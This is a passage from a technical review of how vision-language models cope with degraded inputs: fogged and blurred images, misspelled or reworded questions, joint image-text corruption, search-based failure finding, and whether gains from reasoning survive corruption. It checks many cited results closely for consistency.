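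Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added synthetic fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five models of 2 to 5 billion parameters to identify a marked object from four options. They set the fog's strength as a visibility in metres, using estimated distances. In separate runs they added a fifth option for declining to answer. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-2B, in percent:

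| | Clean | 62.5 m | 15.6 m | 7.8 m | 1.95 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99 | 97 | 74 | 38 | 25 |
| Confidence from option probabilities | 100 | 99 | 91 | 82 | 81 |
| Stated confidence | 95 | 95 | 93 | 90 | 90 |
| Chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" | 1 | 8 | 44 | 85 | 93 |
| Chose "I don't know" | 0 | 1 | 19 | 53 | 64 |

At 1.95 metres the model does no better than guessing, but its confidence is still above 80% by either measure. It declines far more often when the option to decline names the problem with the image. Even so, it picked an object 15% of the time when Fauzan and Surya replaced the picture with plain grey. SmolVLM2 had the opposite problem and chose the longer option to decline on 96% of the clean images. Similarly, Ovis refused every undamaged retinal photograph.

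How often models decline to answer also depends on the form of the question. When Fauzan and Surya asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object was a bicycle, four of the five models declined at most 10% of the time at 7.8 metres and mostly answered "No". *Seeing without Looking* (2026) likewise found that most models rarely chose "unknown" on degraded images when the other options were yes and no. "No" may be a way of reporting that nothing is visible, so these low rates don't show that the models failed to detect the damage.

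Tests at standard severity levels can miss these changes. Fauzan and Surya estimate that ImageNet-C's five fog levels correspond to visibilities from 110 down to 55 metres, and accuracy at those levels stayed within five points of its value on clean images. The gap between confidence and accuracy appeared only in thicker fog.

Larger models also rarely decline to answer unless the prompt encourages it. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, altered images or wording to make college-level science questions unanswerable. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2% of these questions, Qwen2.5-VL-32B 4.0% and GPT-5 4.9%. A prompt that stated the consequences of wrong answers raised the rates to 41.7%, 18.2% and 37.2%, respectively. The same prompt lowered GPT-5's accuracy on answerable questions from 68.3% to 61.8%. The models tended to decline when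 evidence was missing and to attempt an answer when it was only degraded.

Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, found that telling models to abstain if uncertain made them much more reliable on everyday photographs. The instruction did not work for classifying galaxies, where the models lacked the specialist knowledge to judge their own uncertainty.

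Models of similar ability can differ widely in how often they report that something is illegible. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) blurred single labels in scientific charts so that nobody could work them out from the rest of the figure. On undamaged charts, GPT-5.2's descriptions scored 91.6 out of 100 for quality and Gemini 3.1 Pro's scored 90.2. When asked directly about a blurred label, Gemini expressed uncertainty 71% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 8%. GPT-5.2 invented a label in 96% of cases, so some of its replies must have both expressed doubt and supplied an answer. It mentioned the problem more often (23%) when asked only to describe the chart, which suggests that a direct question makes it more likely to give an answer.

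## How much do changes to the text matter?

Typing errors usually lower a current multimodal model's accuracy by a few points, although one open-weight model lost 16 points on medical questions. Rewording a question without changing its meaning barely lowered the scores of older models, but for a third of the questions it changed at least one of a newer model's answers. Whether damaged text or a damaged picture does more harm depends on the task, the model and the amount of damage.

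### One question, altered many ways

| Kind | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | | What is the doctor holding? |
| Character | Neighbouring key | What is the dictor holding? |
| Character | Swapped letters | What is the doctro holding? |
| Character | Missing letter | What is the docor holding? |
| Character | Scanning error | What is the d0ctor holding? |
| Word | Synonym | What is the physician holding? |
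| Word | Swapped words | What is doctor the holding? |
| Word | Missing word | What the doctor holding? |
| Sentence | Passive voice | What is being held by the doctor? |
| Sentence | Translation into German and back | What does the doctor have in her hand? |
| Added text | Irrelevant sentence | The hospital opened in 1974. What is the doctor holding? |
| Translation | Spanish | ¿Qué sostiene la doctora? |

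Qiu and colleagues' 2022 benchmark has 16 types of text edits, which change characters, words or sentences. Later studies added translations and irrelevant sentences. Added text can also be false, like a wrong caption, but then the test measures whether the model relies on the text over the picture.

Severity is usually the probability that each letter changes for character edits, and the number or share of words affected for word edits. Qiu and colleagues set five levels for each character and word edit but only one for each sentence edit, since changes such as putting a sentence in the passive voice have no obvious intermediate levels.

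Ten percent of letters is much more damage than ten percent of words. If each letter changes independently with probability $p$, a word of $L$ letters contains at least one error with probability

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

If each letter is changed independently with probability $p = 0.1$, a six-letter word such as "doctor" has about a 47% chance of being damaged. Deleting a tenth of the words, by comparison, leaves the rest intact.

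A damaged word usually breaks into an unfamiliar series of tokens, as "doctro" does. A tokenizer can only produce tokens that are in its vocabulary, so *Perceive and Calibrate* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of medical questions, is wrong to describe these tokens as outside it.

### Checking that the meaning survives

Deleting "holding" from the example leaves "What is the doctor?", which is a different question. Qiu and colleagues ran a similarity check on altered sentences to try to exclude such cases. They also asked ten volunteers to judge 5,000 picture-caption pairs each, in which either the picture or the caption was damaged. The volunteers judged that 99.0% of the pairs still belonged together.

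That is a loose test, because a caption can still match its image after losing a detail that a question depends on. The automatic check also affects comparisons between text and images, because it removes the most destructive text edits and Qiu and colleagues describe no similar filter for images. At the highest level of noise and blur, the images' structural similarity to the originals fell to between 0.19 and 0.36, where 1 means identical.

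### Do images really matter more than text?

Qiu and colleagues concluded that the twelve models they tested were more sensitive to image changes than to text changes. Only three of the five tasks allow this comparison, because captioning takes only an image as input and image generation takes only text. The conversational models, such as LLaVA, were tested only on captioning, so every result for altered text comes from an older kind of model.

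TCL, an image-text model from 2022, was tested on all three comparable tasks. Retrieval is matching pictures with captions. Visual reasoning is judging whether a sentence is true of a pair of pictures, and visual entailment is judging whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives TCL's relative drops, which are losses as a share of the clean score.

| Task (dataset) | 17 image corruptions | All 16 text edits | Six character edits |
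|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (Flickr30K) | 10.0% | 5.1% | 11.6% |
| Visual reasoning (NLVR2) | 4.4% | about 5% | 10.8% |
| Visual entailment (SNLI-VE) | 4.3% | 8.2% | 16.4% |

The published average for text in visual reasoning is 11.0%, but TCL's scores for the individual edits imply about 5%.

In retrieval, corrupted images reduced TCL's performance twice as much as altered text did, but in visual entailment they reduced it about half as much. This may be because a caption with one damaged word can still fit its own picture better than any of the other 999 pictures in the test, whereas in entailment a single word can decide whether a sentence is true.

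Character edits alone did more harm than image corruptions in all three tasks. The average drop across all text edits in retrieval is small because most of the other edits had little effect. Replacing random letters lowered TCL's retrieval score by 14.1%, but using synonyms lowered it by only 3.3%, translating the text into German and back by 1.2%, and rewriting it in the active voice by 0.2%. A benchmark with more sentence edits would have shown an even smaller average drop for text.

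Results for other models also vary by task. On Flickr30K, average performance across seven model versions fell 12.7% with corrupted images and 7.1% with altered text. Only CLIP without fine-tuning dropped more with altered text (7.8%) than with corrupted images (6.5%). On visual reasoning, ViLT's performance fell 4.7% with corrupted images and 6.9% with altered text.

The two remaining tasks each cover changes to only images or only text. In captioning, corrupting the images lowered LLaVA's score for word overlap with human captions by 11.2%. In image generation, replacing random letters in the prompt led a detector to find about 13% fewer of the requested objects in Stable Diffusion's pictures. Rewriting the prompt in the active voice made almost no difference.

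Some of the published numbers look wrong. ALBEF's accuracy on visual reasoning fell from 83% to about 53%, close to guessing, even when the only change was to brighten the picture or put the sentence in the active voice. This suggests a faulty setup. BLIP's scores under sentence edits are consistent with a test of just 39 items, although the test set has 6,967. In visual entailment, TCL scored exactly 79.84% under five different text edits on a validation set of 6,576 sentences, which could hardly happen by chance. The finding that character edits do more harm is easier to trust, because it appears across models and tasks.

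### Rewording and translation change many answers

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, measured how often a model's answers change, whether or not its accuracy falls. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two pictures that require different answers. A separate language model wrote ten rephrasings of each question and translated the question into 11 languages, adding a request to answer in English. They also altered each picture in 27 ways, including shifts of up to 16 pixels, slight shrinking, 30-degree rotations and short text overlays.

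Rosenfeld and colleagues call an answer stable if it is the same for every version in a group. The model answered 78.7% of the unaltered questions correctly.

| Group of changes | Questions with a stable answer | Accuracy on those questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rephrasings | 67% | 85% |
| 11 translations | 61% | 87% |
| 27 image changes | 71% | 88% |
| Rephrasings and image changes | 55% | 89% |
| All three groups | 43% | 91% |

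In one case, the model answered yes to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" and no to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" Some of the instability may come from the rephrasings, which were written by a language model, since one that changed the meaning could correctly get a different answer. The 71% share for image changes is also approximate, because another table in the paper implies 64%.

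The pictures had 27 versions and the rephrasings only ten, so the two groups are not directly comparable, because each extra version is another chance for the answer to change. Using fewer image changes could only raise the share of stable answers for images, which would make rewording look worse by comparison.

Some rephrasings must have corrected a wrong answer. The table implies that, among questions where at least one rephrasing changed the model's answer, the model answered about 66% correctly in their original wording. This is only moderately better than guessing, since many NaturalBench questions have only two possible answers.

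Rewording and image changes also tend to affect the same questions. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that 55% of the questions were stable under both, compared with about 48% if the two kinds of instability were unrelated. They attribute most of this link to the model's confidence. But confidence correlated much more strongly with stability under image changes (0.76) than under rephrasing (0.28), so a confident answer may still depend on the wording.

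Small image changes affected the proprietary models about as often as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Sideways shifts changed at least one answer for 19% of the images with GPT-4o and 17% with both Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Rosenfeld and colleagues report no rephrasing results for the two proprietary models. The shifts are also relevant to the idea that the borders between image patches make models fragile. A single shift changed about 6% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers, so the position of the borders may matter a little, but this figure doesn't show whether accuracy fell.

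### Typing errors in medical questions

Xu and colleagues measured accuracy directly, using questions about medical scans from a dataset called SLAKE. They mixed four kinds of typing error in one test. In another, they left the questions alone and added the stripes that appear in a CT scan when the scanner records too few views. These are the results on questions with a fixed set of answers:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Drop from typing errors (points) | Drop from CT stripes (points) |
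|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 79.6% | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 70.7% | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| InternVL-3-9B | 75.7% | 16.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9% | 7.1 | 13.2 |
| Lingshu-7B | 78.6% | 9.3 | 1.4 |

Whether image or text changes do more harm depends on the model, even when the questions and the damage are the same. Typing errors lowered the score of Lingshu-7B, a medical model whose training included SLAKE, much more than the stripes did, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell more with the stripes. Training on SLAKE's images might have made Lingshu-7B less sensitive to the stripes, but Xu and colleagues did not test this. The scores are consistent with a set of 280 questions, in which case GPT-5-Mini's 2.5-point difference amounts to seven questions and could be due to chance.

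A second test measured the effect of each type of error separately on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using about 540 questions. The model's accuracy on clean inputs was 75.1%. Inserting letters lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, deleting them by 4.5, replacing them by 4.6 and swapping them by 5.4. Insertion may be milder because it leaves all the original letters in place. The other three results differ by only a few questions.

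Adding unrelated sentences did far more harm. In the paper's table, accuracy fell from 75.09% to 58.12%, a loss of 16.97 points, but the text gives the loss as 19.97. Xu and colleagues included this edit because clinicians may give background irrelevant to their question. If the result holds elsewhere, removing unrelated text from a prompt would help more than correcting its spelling.

### How can a model cope with misspelled words?

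In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) tested how five text-only language models of 1 to 32 billion parameters recover from damaged text in science, commonsense and reading questions. In four separate conditions, they deleted words, replaced them with common words such as "the", shuffled the letters inside them, or added irrelevant sentences. Severity was the share of tokens affected, from 10% to 100%.

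Garg and Beck found that accuracy fell as severity rose, but that misspelling words did less harm than deleting or replacing them. This seems to contradict Qiu and colleagues, who found character edits the most harmful. The difference is probably due partly to how each study sets severity. Garg and Beck selected words until they reached the same share of tokens for each type of edit, which removes the advantage that word edits have when a benchmark counts letters. When misspelling words, they also kept the first and last letters and skipped words of three letters or fewer. Their models are also much newer and larger, and were probably trained on text with many more typing errors.

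To trace the recovery, Garg and Beck ran each model on damaged text, replaced its internal vectors at chosen positions with vectors from the clean run, and measured how much the score of the correct answer changed. In the first layers, replacing the vectors at damaged words had the largest effect. In deeper layers, the largest effect came from replacing those at undamaged words, and finally at the last position, where the model produces its answer. In "What is the doctro holding?", the model might likewise combine the pieces of "doctro" with "holding" and the answer options, which together make the question clear.

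Models can develop this tolerance without being trained on damaged text. Garg and Beck trained a small model only on clean sequences of numbers, and it continued about half of them correctly when 40% of the numbers were wrong. After further training on damaged sequences, it could do the same when 90% were wrong.

The same experiments suggest why the model tolerates changes only up to a point. Small shifts away from the clean internal vectors changed the correct answer's score by small, predictable amounts. Larger shifts changed the score irregularly, and the irregularity was about eight times greater for inputs the model got wrong than for those it got right. This is a correlation, so the irregularity may be a symptom of failure rather than its cause.

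Damaged text also changes the model's internal vectors, and a simple classifier could use them to tell damaged text from clean text almost perfectly. Predicting which damaged questions the model would get wrong was harder. Given one question the model got wrong and one it got right, a classifier using first-layer vectors rated the wrong one as riskier about 78% of the time. A system could use this prediction to decide when to ask the user to rephrase before it answers.

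Garg and Beck found irrelevant sentences the least harmful of their four edits, while Xu and colleagues found them the most harmful of theirs. Garg and Beck added short statements such as "Fish swim," which are easy to ignore, and never added more text than the original contained. In Xu and colleagues' study, an unrelated sentence could easily be longer than the brief medical question it was added to. The studies also used different models and covered different subject areas, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

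The picture may also help a multimodal model work out what a misspelled word refers to. Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, illustrate this with a question about "sknuks" beside a picture of a skunk. They inserted, deleted and replaced random letters at five severity levels in questions from GQA, a dataset about everyday scenes. They tested SmolVLM models with 256 million, 500 million and 2 billion parameters and LLaVA-OneVision models with 4 billion and 8 billion.

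Ryan and colleagues' baseline models, which had ordinary fine-tuning without added captions, generally lost a larger share of their accuracy than versions trained with image captions added to the text. But the researchers note that the caption-trained models also struggled with damaged text, so the picture did not fully make up for it. Measuring how much the picture helps would require asking the same clean and misspelled questions with and without it. If the picture helps a model recover, typing errors should reduce accuracy by fewer points when it is present, at least on questions the model can also answer from the text alone.

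### Can image and text damage share a scale?

Severity levels aren't comparable even between two image corruptions, so they can't show whether changes to text or images matter more. The effects of both also vary so widely that the choice of changes to test can determine which appears to matter more. On medical scans, image artefacts lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 1.6 to 23.0 points, depending on the artefact, and text edits lowered it by 1.8 to 17.0 points.

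Similarity scores don't put image changes and text changes on a common scale. An image score measures how closely two pictures match in their patterns of pixels, while a text score measures how close two sentences are in meaning, as another model represents it, so a score of 0.8 for two pictures can't be assumed equivalent to 0.8 for two sentences.

Another option is to divide each drop in accuracy by what the damaged input contributes. Relative corruption error already does this for images. The equivalent for text would divide the drop by the accuracy lost when the model sees only the picture and answer options, without the question. Suppose a model scores 90% normally, 50% without the picture and 30% without the question. An 8-point drop would be 20% of the picture's 40-point contribution but 13% of the question's 60-point contribution. This makes the losses easier to compare, but the amount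 of damage done to each input would still be arbitrary.

The right way to set those amounts depends on the purpose. A developer deciding what to fix first could measure how often users send blurred photographs and misspelled questions, and how severe the blur and misspellings are, then test the model on similar inputs. Researchers who want to know which input a model handles less well could match the damage by its effect on people. For example, they could find the amount of blur and the rate of typing errors that each lower human accuracy by five points, then test the model on the same questions with the same damage. If the model lost 15 points to the blur and five to the typing errors, it would be weaker at handling the picture than the text.

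## What happens when image and text are altered together?

Someone who sends a blurry photograph may also mistype the question about it. A joint perturbation changes the image and the text of the same question at once, and the harm can be larger or smaller than the two separate drops suggest. The difference is the interaction. If $d_I$ is the drop from the damaged image alone, $d_T$ the drop from the damaged text alone and $d_{IT}$ the drop from both, then

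$$\text{interaction} = d_{IT} - (d_I + d_T).$$

These invented accuracies, in percent, are for a model answering questions with four options. The interaction, in points, follows in parentheses.

| Image | Clean text | Few typing errors | Many typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 | 86 | 75 |
| Mild blur | 85 | 81 (0) | 68 (+2) |
| Strong blur | 70 | 64 (+2) | 45 (+10) |
| Extreme blur | 35 | 32 (−1) | 27 (−7) |

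Mild blur lowers the score by 5 points, a few typing errors lower it by 4, and both together lower it by 9, so the damage is additive. Strong blur lowers it by 20 points and many typing errors by 15, but together they lower it by 45. The damage compounds here, perhaps because the model needed a clear picture to work out the misspelled words. With extreme blur and many typing errors, the damage is saturated, because the joint drop is 63 points while the separate drops add up to 70.

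Saturation can hide compounding. Guessing gets a quarter of these questions right, so the joint drop can hardly exceed 65 points. If the separate drops add up to 70 points, the interaction will be −5 or lower, even if the two kinds of damage strongly reinforce each other inside the model. Compounding is therefore easiest to detect at moderate severity.

Even if image and text damage were unrelated, their effects wouldn't add up exactly, because a model can lose each correct answer only once. If blur spoils 20 of 90 correct answers and typing errors spoil 15, about 3 answers would be in both groups by chance. Both together would then spoil about 32 answers rather than 35, an interaction of about −3.

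### A full grid of image and text damage

Many studies alter both images and text, but never at the same time. Ryan and colleagues, for instance, tested image noise and character edits separately. At the highest level of each, their baseline 2-billion-parameter SmolVLM lost 9.7% of its accuracy to the noise and 54.9% to the edits, but the loss from both together is unknown. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) also keeps the image clean when it damages the text.

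*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested every combination of five image corruptions (blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness and contrast) and five kinds of text edit (typing errors, neighbouring-key errors, scanning errors, and changes to spacing and capitals), each at four levels. Each of its 1,500 questions has one clean version, 20 with only the image changed, 20 with only the text changed, and 400 that pair those same altered images and texts. Four models gave 2.6 million short free-form answers in total, and a small language model graded those that didn't exactly match a reference answer.

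Wan and Wang report average accuracies, which are enough to calculate the average interaction. Their grid pairs every image change with every text change, so the additive prediction is the average accuracy drop from image changes plus the average drop from text changes.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Additive prediction (points) | Joint drop (points) | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
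| BLIP-2 | 41.33 | 2.66 | 2.75 | +0.09 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69.13 | 2.46 | 2.50 | +0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.47 | 4.18 | 4.19 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.60 | 2.64 | 2.64 | 0.00 |

On average, the damage is mild and almost perfectly additive. The text edits skip numbers, negations and short words, and they sometimes leave a short question unchanged. Both inputs changed in only about half of the joint versions, but the interaction would still be below about 0.2 points if only those were counted. An average of zero could also result from losses that compound in some parts of the grid and overlap in others. Wan and Wang provide the response grids with their paper, so anyone could check each combination.

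Results for individual questions differ considerably from the average. Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly in the clean version and all 40 versions with a single change, but it got 28.7% of them wrong in at least one version where image and text were both altered. The share was 25.8% for Qwen3-VL, 21.3% for LLaVA and 61.4% for BLIP-2, although the BLIP-2 figure is based on only 145 questions.

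These failures can occur even when the average interaction is zero, because other questions cancel them out. A question answered correctly under each change alone but wrongly under both adds one to the total interaction. A question answered wrongly under either change alone and under both subtracts one, because the additive prediction counts its loss twice. A question also subtracts one if one change makes the answer wrong and adding the other makes it right again.

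The two Qwen models got only about 0.5% and 0.4% of the joint answers to these questions wrong, and the errors were concentrated on a minority of fragile questions, with about seven errors each. If the errors had fallen at random, more than 80% of the questions would have at least one, because each question has 400 joint versions.

Testing only the strongest combinations misses many failures. Among questions that each model also answered correctly under all 25 combinations of top-level damage, Qwen2.5-VL still failed on 14.1% at milder settings and Qwen3-VL on 11.4%. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL changed its answer from "Black" to "Brown" under slight blur and a few scanning errors, but answered correctly under every top-level combination. The text edits at each level fall on different letters, so a higher level doesn't include the lower level's damage. Blur with neighbouring-key errors was the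 riskiest combination for both Qwen models. When neither change alone caused an error, the two together did so 4.0% of the time for Qwen2.5-VL and 2.4% for Qwen3-VL.

Most of the failures appear to be real. When Wan and Wang reran every joint failure of the Qwen models, about 90% failed again. Of the matched versions that had passed, fewer than 1% failed when rerun. They also reviewed by hand 71 of the most doubtful cases, which came from questions with only one failure each, and judged 57 valid.

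An evaluator who can't test all 400 combinations could use results from older models to choose which ones to test. Testing the 25 combinations that had most often broken the other three models found about 80% of the fragile questions for each Qwen model, while starting with the strongest damage found 65% to 68%.

### Do joint failures require an interaction?

A model can tolerate two changes separately and fail under both even if neither makes the other worse. Each may weaken its support for the right answer, and together they may push a wrong answer into first place. Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTest*, use the model's probabilities to find out how often this explains a joint failure. For each version of a question they compute a margin $\eta$, the log-probability of the best accepted answer minus that of the wrong answer the model gave under both changes. The additive prediction is

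$$\tilde{\eta}_{IT} = \eta_I + \eta_T - \eta_{\text{clean}}.$$

Suppose the model's margin is 3.0 on the clean question, 1.2 with only the image altered and 1.4 with only the text altered. It answers correctly in all three cases. The two changes lower the margin by 1.8 and 1.6, so adding their effects predicts a margin of −0.4 when both are made, which is enough to explain a wrong answer. If altering the text had left a margin of 2.4, the predicted margin for both changes would be 0.6, and a wrong answer would mean that the two changes interact.

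Only 16.5% of the scored joint failures required one. This figure comes mostly from models fine-tuned for a single task, such as BLIP and ViLT, and the edits were rewritten sentences and pictures altered by a generative model. It may not hold for blur and typing errors in conversational models. It still offers a likely explanation for the failures in the grid, where a small additional change might be enough to make a model fail a question it could barely answer correctly.

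An image edit and a text edit that each preserve the right answer can change it when combined. Duan and colleagues used a separate model to check whether each apparent failure was genuine. Across their tests, this check confirmed 86% to 92% of the failures from image changes but only 75% to 83% of those from joint changes. A study without such a check will probably overstate the harm from joint changes.

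### Searching for small changes that cause errors

With a grid, researchers choose the combinations to test in advance. MoST, which Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026) introduced in *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, instead searches for a harmful combination for each picture. The prompt names one or more objects, and the model must return a box around each in JSON. The score is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover, and ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

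1. The model first locates the objects in the undamaged picture, which is eligible only if the score is at least 0.5.
2. The software creates 50 recipes. Each sets severities between 0 and 1 for 12 image changes, such as blur, fog and warping, and eight text changes, such as misspellings, synonyms and garbled text before the instruction. A shared budget of 1 limits the total, so a recipe that spends 0.7 on text has at most 0.3 for the image.
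3. The model answers under each recipe. The software records the box score, the difference in pixels and the difference in meaning between the two prompts, as estimated by another model. The search tries to make all three small.
4. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the recipes with the best trade-offs, mixes and varies them, and tests the results, for up to 100 generations.
5. The search stops early if a recipe brings the box score to 0.25 or less while keeping both changes within fixed limits.

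Weissl and colleagues ran this search separately for changes to the image, to the text, and to both together. They tested four models (Qwen3-VL-4B, Kimi-VL, InternVL3.5-8B and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni) on four kinds of scene (one object, several objects of one kind, objects of different kinds, and driving), for a total of 16 model-scene settings.

For Qwen3-VL on single-object images, joint search produced badly placed boxes for 52.6% of the images, text-only search for 43.2% and image-only search for 4.2%. If replies with no boxes also count as failures, text-only search has a higher failure rate than joint search, at 93.7% compared with 89.5%. The next table gives failure rates on single-object images, in percent, and also counts malformed replies, which the software could not read as JSON. I calculated the number of eligible images from the published rates.

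| Model | Eligible pictures | Image only | Text only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95 | 6.3 | 93.7 | 92.6 |
| Kimi-VL | 52 | 84.6 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 32 | 78.1 | 90.6 | 96.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 96 | 20.8 | 100 | 84.4 |

In tests that paired results from the same picture, joint search was not significantly more successful than text-only search in any of the 16 settings. The only significant difference favoured text-only search, for Nemotron in this table. Joint search can use its whole budget on text, so it can try every text-only recipe, and when it does worse it has missed a better recipe that it could have tried.

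Joint search needed significantly smaller text edits than text-only search in 12 of the 16 settings. Weissl and colleagues see this as the clearer advantage of joint search, but part of the difference probably comes from how the searches were set up. Joint recipes split their budget between image and text from the start, so they begin with weaker text changes, and the search often stops early. For Nemotron on scenes with different kinds of objects, every text-only search that ended with readable boxes stopped within its first 50 recipes. An equally small text edit might have worked alone if the search had continued.

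Most of Kimi-VL's failures were malformed replies. On driving scenes, joint search produced badly placed boxes for 10% of the pictures, but the failure rate was 100% when malformed replies were included. Image-only search also reached 100%, so garbled instructions can't be the whole explanation. A developer would need to fix the reply format before learning much from these tests about how well Kimi-VL locates objects when its inputs are damaged.

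Some settings also have very few eligible pictures. InternVL3.5 located the objects well enough in only six undamaged driving scenes, so its failure rates of 100% for text-only search and 66.7% for joint search differ by two scenes. The published driving rates are consistent with a starting set of 56 scenes, although Weissl and colleagues describe 100.

None of these rates estimates how often a user would see an error. A search can try up to 5,050 recipes on one picture and succeeds if any one of them works, so its results are closer to the worst case than to the average. The worst case and the average can differ widely. In the grid, few joint answers were wrong, but many questions failed at least once.

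### Can people still do the task?

Weissl and colleagues showed 144 of the altered pictures and prompts to paid online workers, who made 2,976 assessments. The workers could draw boxes or reject a case as unclear. Their acceptance rate ranged from 60.2% for cases made for Nemotron to 75.9% for those made for Kimi-VL. On accepted cases, the workers' average box scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.54, while the models scored between 0.01 and 0.24. When each rejection counted as zero, the workers averaged 0.30 to 0.42, still higher than the models.

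Many of the failures are therefore not due to unreadable inputs. But the search chose these cases to make the models fail, which favours people in the comparison, and the workers agreed only slightly on which cases were clear enough. They rejected 21.6% of the Qwen3-VL cases because of the prompt, so some of that model's apparent weakness on text comes from instructions that people couldn't follow either. Without scores for people on the undamaged pictures, it is also unclear how much the damage lowered their scores.

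Latif, Shiper and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers*, tested people on multiple-choice questions with both the image and the text corrupted. People averaged about 80%, and scores were similar across question types. Latif and colleagues describe this as a loss of roughly 20%, which assumes that people would answer every clean question correctly. If people would miss some clean questions too, the loss due to corruption is smaller.

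Latif and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.6, InstructBLIP, Janus-Pro, Idefics2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash with 18 image corruptions and 18 text corruptions. The questions came from DARE, a benchmark that covers counting, order, trick questions and visual common sense. The models' average accuracies stayed below 65% for every corruption type, well short of the human average. Warping, rain, shot noise and zoom blur were the most harmful image corruptions. Lookalike characters, scanning errors and synonyms were among the most harmful text changes.

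They also built a system to repair the inputs before the model receives them. For images, they trained a separate network to undo each of the 18 corruptions, and a classifier apparently chooses which network to use. For text, they prompted a language model, without examples, to rewrite the damaged question. They then compared four conditions: both inputs corrupted, only the text repaired, only the image repaired, and both repaired.

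Latif and colleagues report that the repairs raised overall accuracy by up to 5.5%, and by up to 9% on some tasks. Repairing only the text worked best for LLaVA-1.6, InstructBLIP and Gemini, while Janus-Pro and Idefics2 did best with both repairs. But on warped pictures, image repair lowered Gemini's accuracy more than any other model's, and the repaired pictures remained far from the originals.

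Image size may be part of the problem, because Latif and colleagues trained the repair networks on pictures resized to 224 by 224 pixels. If the repaired pictures stay that small, they lose detail that the models could have used. The four conditions can't separate this loss from the benefit of removing the corruption. They also can't show how image and text corruption interact, because a repaired input is not the same as a clean one. Adding the original image with corrupted text, and the corrupted image with the original text, would make it possible to calculate both.

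## Do gains on clean benchmarks survive corruption?

Developers usually present an improved model with higher scores on clean benchmarks. The surviving gain is the part of that advantage that remains on damaged inputs. It equals the improved model's accuracy minus the baseline's, measured at the same perturbation and severity. If the clean accuracies are $A_1$ for the improved model and $A_0$ for the baseline, and damage lowers them by $d_1$ and $d_0$, then

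$$\text{surviving gain} = (A_1 - A_0) - (d_1 - d_0).$$

The gain shrinks if the improved model loses more points than the baseline, but it disappears only if the extra loss is as large as the whole clean gain. These invented results show a typical pattern:

| | Clean | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy (%) | 50 | 45 | 38 | 30 |
| Improved model's accuracy (%) | 70 | 62 | 50 | 36 |
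| Surviving gain (points) | 20 | 17 | 12 | 6 |
| Baseline's relative drop | | 10% | 24% | 40% |
| Improved model's relative drop | | 11% | 29% | 49% |

The improved model is more accurate than the baseline at every corruption level, but it also has the larger relative drop. It scores 1.4 times as high as the baseline on clean images and 1.2 times as high at the high corruption level. Any fall in this ratio means that the improved model has lost a larger share of its clean accuracy than the baseline has, but it remains more accurate as long as the ratio is above 1.

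Gains on clean benchmarks are hard to preserve fully under corruption. When corruption removes all the useful evidence from an image, each model is about as accurate as it would be without the image. A gain that came only from better use of images must then fall to about zero, but a gain from better general knowledge could persist.

### Thinking helps until the evidence is gone

Saxena and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3-VL in three ways. The ordinary models answered once directly with a letter and once with a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning first. The third test used the separate Thinking versions, which Qwen trained to reason at length. The table shows how many points each kind of reasoning gained or lost relative to direct answers. The last column averages over all 133 corrupted settings.

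| Benchmark | Model | Change | Clean gain | Average surviving gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 4B | Chain-of-thought prompt | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | 4B | Thinking version | +12.0 | +9.0 |
| MMMU-Pro | 8B | Chain-of-thought prompt | +6.8 | +4.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | 8B | Thinking version | +14.8 | +11.5 |
| MMBench | 4B | Chain-of-thought prompt | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| MMBench | 4B | Thinking version | +0.9 | +1.0 |
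| MMBench | 8B | Chain-of-thought prompt | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| MMBench | 8B | Thinking version | +0.9 | +0.4 |

On MMMU-Pro, the Thinking version of the 8B model keeps more than three-quarters of its advantage over direct answers under corruption. It starts at 50.0%, against 35.2% for direct answers, and drops by an average of 3.8 points, seven times the direct-answer drop of about 0.5 points. The preprint reports the 3.8-point drop, while the direct-answer figure comes from multiplying the model's mean relative corruption error (4.7%) by its visual gain (11.4 points).

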